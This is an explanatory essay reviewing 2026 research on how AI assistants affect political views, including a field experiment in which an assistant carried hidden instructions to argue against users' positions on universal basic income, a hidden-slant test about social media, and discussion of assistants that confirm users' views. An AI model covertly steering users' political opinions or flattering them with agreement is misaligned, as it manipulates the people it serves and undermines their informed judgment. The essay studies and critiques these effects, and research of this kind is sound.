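People use AI assistants more for politics when they have a vote to cast. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on other contests. Anna and Ben's rent control vote is one of these ballot measures, where people may have few other sources to compare with the assistant's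 answer.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data that Anthropic released, found a similar pattern in spring 2026. Politics was the main topic of about 0.5% of American conversations, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. In states with primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% compared with other states.

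### An assistant that quietly argued back for eight weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an assistant could change people's minds during everyday use. They built a chatbot platform much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it before the experiment began. During the experiment, they chose their own topics and earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

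The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fit naturally, such as after a question about jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, and at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

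| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for the side argued, on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of quiet persuasion was statistically significant in a test for movement in the intended direction only, but it could be close to zero.

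One reason for the small effect is that UBI rarely came up, although the researchers had chosen it partly because it relates to everyday concerns. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then gave all participants an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still never encountered UBI. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly two per person over the eight weeks.

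But rarity can't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 on people who heard the argument because of the hidden instructions, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passing remarks also contained less argument, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing may also have widened the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people in the other group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. The researchers had planned a follow-up survey to measure how long each effect lasted, but cancelled it because the effect of quiet persuasion was so small.

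An earlier test on the same platform found that a hidden slant can affect people's attitudes when they are discussing the subject itself. In July, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present it as good for mental health to half of them and to give the rest a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were in place and by 0.10 three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the difference was 0.03 and could have been due to chance. If Ben asks about rent control, his conversation is closer to this test than to a conversation about taxes that includes a remark about UBI.

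### Whether agreement would be just as rare

An assistant that rarely discusses politics with Ben has little opportunity to challenge his views or reinforce them. The 3,160 participants had 1,501 conversations about the midterms during the eight weeks, fewer than one for every two people. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

But agreement has two advantages over opposition. The hidden persuader had to find an opportunity to persuade, while an agreeable assistant can respond whenever a user states a political view. Users also seem to notice opposition more. People in the quiet persuasion group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were slightly less willing to keep using it, while people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered an agreeing chatbot unbiased. An assistant could therefore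 confirm users' views for years with less risk of losing them.

Velez and colleagues didn't test agreement, and they studied only one issue, chosen because few Americans have firm views on it. They expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues. But people may bring up a prominent issue more often, which would give an assistant more chances to influence them. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of quiet persuasion grew over the eight weeks, but people may use an assistant for years.

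The study also didn't observe entirely ordinary use. Participants earned money for their conversations and knew they might encounter persuasive information. They were more politically engaged and more Democratic than voters in the three states as a whole.

### Political arguments on Reddit before and after ChatGPT

AI can also affect what people hear from one another if they use it to write their arguments. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They collected comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier for comparison. The data covered 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

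The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on the words and phrases each side in Congress favoured in 2021. They then sorted commenters into liberal, neutral and conservative groups by their average score between June and the start of December 2021.

The researchers couldn't observe who had used ChatGPT, so they used an OpenAI detection tool that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. They counted a comment as ChatGPT's if that probability was below 30%. Comments with low scores also tended to be longer and more predictably worded, as AI-generated text often is.

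Compared with the change a year earlier, liberal authors moved 0.0030 points to the left after the launch and conservative authors 0.0026 points to the right. Wang and colleagues equate these shifts with moving the median liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They attribute the change to echoing. Replies that the tool classified as ChatGPT's leaned towards the slant of the post they answered more than human replies did. This reinforced views when people answered their own side and softened them when they answered the other. Comments also became less hostile.

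The claim that ChatGPT widened the gap between the two sides has a serious weakness. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows each group's average slant relative to its level in autumn 2021. Positive numbers mean a more conservative slant.

| Three months from | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
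| September 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022, after ChatGPT's launch | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Neither group's slant changed much when ChatGPT was released. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the middle. Compared with that shift, the lack of movement a year later looks like polarisation.

That earlier movement could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose someone with no strong politics posts three comments in autumn 2021 that happen to contain conservative phrases, so the researchers classify this person as conservative. The next comments are more typical, and the person seems to move towards the middle that winter. This adjustment is over by autumn 2022, so no similar movement follows ChatGPT's launch. Subtracting one year's change from the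 other then gives an apparent effect of ChatGPT even if there was none.

This problem should be worst for authors who comment rarely, because chance has more influence on their averages. The estimated effect was indeed about four times as large among less active authors as among active ones. Wang and colleagues think less active authors changed more because they used ChatGPT more. But the length of less active authors' comments hardly changed after ChatGPT's launch, and the detection tool rated their comments slightly more likely to be written by a human than before.

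The researchers also tried false launch dates and found no polarisation. This doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because changing the date also changes which months overlap with the period used to sort authors. A better test would sort authors using comments from before September 2021.

The evidence of echoing doesn't depend on the comparison between years, but it has other weaknesses. The detection tool makes mistakes, and the slant score is based on word choice, so a reply that repeats a post's phrases to rebut them will seem to share the post's slant.

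The fall in hostility is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT. It was about three times as large among active authors, who showed less sign of using ChatGPT. The months before the launch included the 2022 midterm campaign, while the comparison year had no midterms, so people may have calmed down after the election. People who comment more politely also don't necessarily dislike the other side less.

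### How people use the rest of the web

If an assistant leaves out the tenants' case, the omission matters less when Ben still reads other sources. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, examined browsing records for 4,394 people who began using assistants regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. They then visited a larger number of different websites each week than before. The increase shrank over the next 12 weeks but didn't disappear. Their use of search engines also rose at first, then declined.

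The researchers also studied 308 Chrome users in 2025, dividing their activity into sessions separated by at least 30 minutes of inactivity. Among people who used assistants, sessions with both an assistant and a search engine covered an average of 20.8 sites, compared with 17.1 for sessions with only a search engine and about six for sessions with only an assistant.

Assistant-only sessions were also much shorter, so the last figure may not justify the fear that assistants keep people away from other sources. After allowing for session length and for differences between people, Gholami and colleagues found no clear difference between assistant-only and search-only sessions. Sessions that combined the two still covered about two more sites than search-only sessions.

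These results don't show that assistants cause people to explore more. Someone may start using an assistant because they are planning a house move or writing a thesis, and visit more sites for the same reason. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify*, people using ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google. Both findings could be true if people with an assistant need fewer sites for each question and use the time they save to look into other questions.

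People can also visit more sites without encountering more political views. Ben could visit five more shopping sites, or five more sites run by landlords' groups. Gholami and colleagues measured how many sites people visited and how concentrated their visits were, but not the sites' politics. No published study seems to have compared the political mix of people's browsing before and after they adopted an assistant. Researchers could make that comparison by scoring browsing records like these with the kind of partisan scores Robertson and colleagues used for Google results.

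### How often assistants confirm one-sided claims

Conversation records could show how assistants respond when users make one-sided political claims, but the published analyses don't report this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how the company let three outside groups study its usage data from April and May 2026. A group at Oxford examined how people seemed to feel during about 250,000 conversations. Its early results showed that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and to be more positive when it was warm. A Stanford group studied what work people delegated to Claude, and the research organisation METR studied how much time Claude saved programmers.

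The closest published figure is Anthropic's estimate of how often Claude was sycophantic when people sought personal guidance, but the rate for political claims could be quite different.

The outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped results, never the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that this method can exaggerate problems, because if a question asks Claude to identify a fault in every conversation, it will find one even where there is little to criticise. A study of political agreement would therefore need an option for conversations in which the user made no political claim. It would also need to distinguish agreeing with a well-supported claim from accepting a weak one or leaving out the other side.

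Some researchers object that companies publish only the usage data they want people to see, as Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. One response is the AI Observatory, a public platform combining seven sets of conversations that users of several assistants agreed to share. Outsiders could use such data to check companies' claims, though people willing to share it may not be typical users.

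### Forecasts about society as a whole

The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even if they use AI widely, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. It predicts larger effects where AI makes it cheaper for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor others, and where governments build their preferred narratives into the technology.

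The records from Claude and the UBI experiment fit the first part of this forecast. Politics is a small part of what users discuss with assistants, and occasional remarks barely changed people's views. Surveys also suggest that people who already follow politics use chatbots for it more.

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, expects chatbots to draw people towards better sources and away from the polarising fringe, if people use them instead of scrolling through a feed. Kotran points out that social media rewards engagement, whereas a chatbot answers the question someone asks, and that developers have a commercial reason to make models accurate because lawyers, bankers and other business customers depend on them.

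The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar case. According to the news site Hvylya, he builds on the writer Dylan Matthews's description of language models as an "epistemically converging" technology, one that brings people's sense of reality closer together. A second Hvylya article reports Williams's view that chatbots move public opinion away from populist narratives and towards expert consensus.

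The Financial Times simulation that inspired Kotran supports this only if real users respond as its formula assumes. It is also unclear whether assistants are replacing social media. Gholami and colleagues' results suggest that assistants have so far added to people's web use, but the study didn't report time spent on social media. Still, the UBI experiment doesn't refute the optimistic forecast. Williams's argument doesn't require assistants to bring up politics in conversations about other things, and accurate answers to the questions people do ask could have effects that take years to appear.

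Even if the optimists are right that assistants move people closer to expert opinion, people won't necessarily hear more sides. An assistant that drew everyone towards most economists' view of rent control would move Anna closer to Ben, but Ben might hear no more of the tenants' case than before. Williams thinks social media helped populists partly by exposing voters to views common outside the elite. If assistants reduce that exposure, people could become better informed and agree more while hearing a narrower range of opinions.
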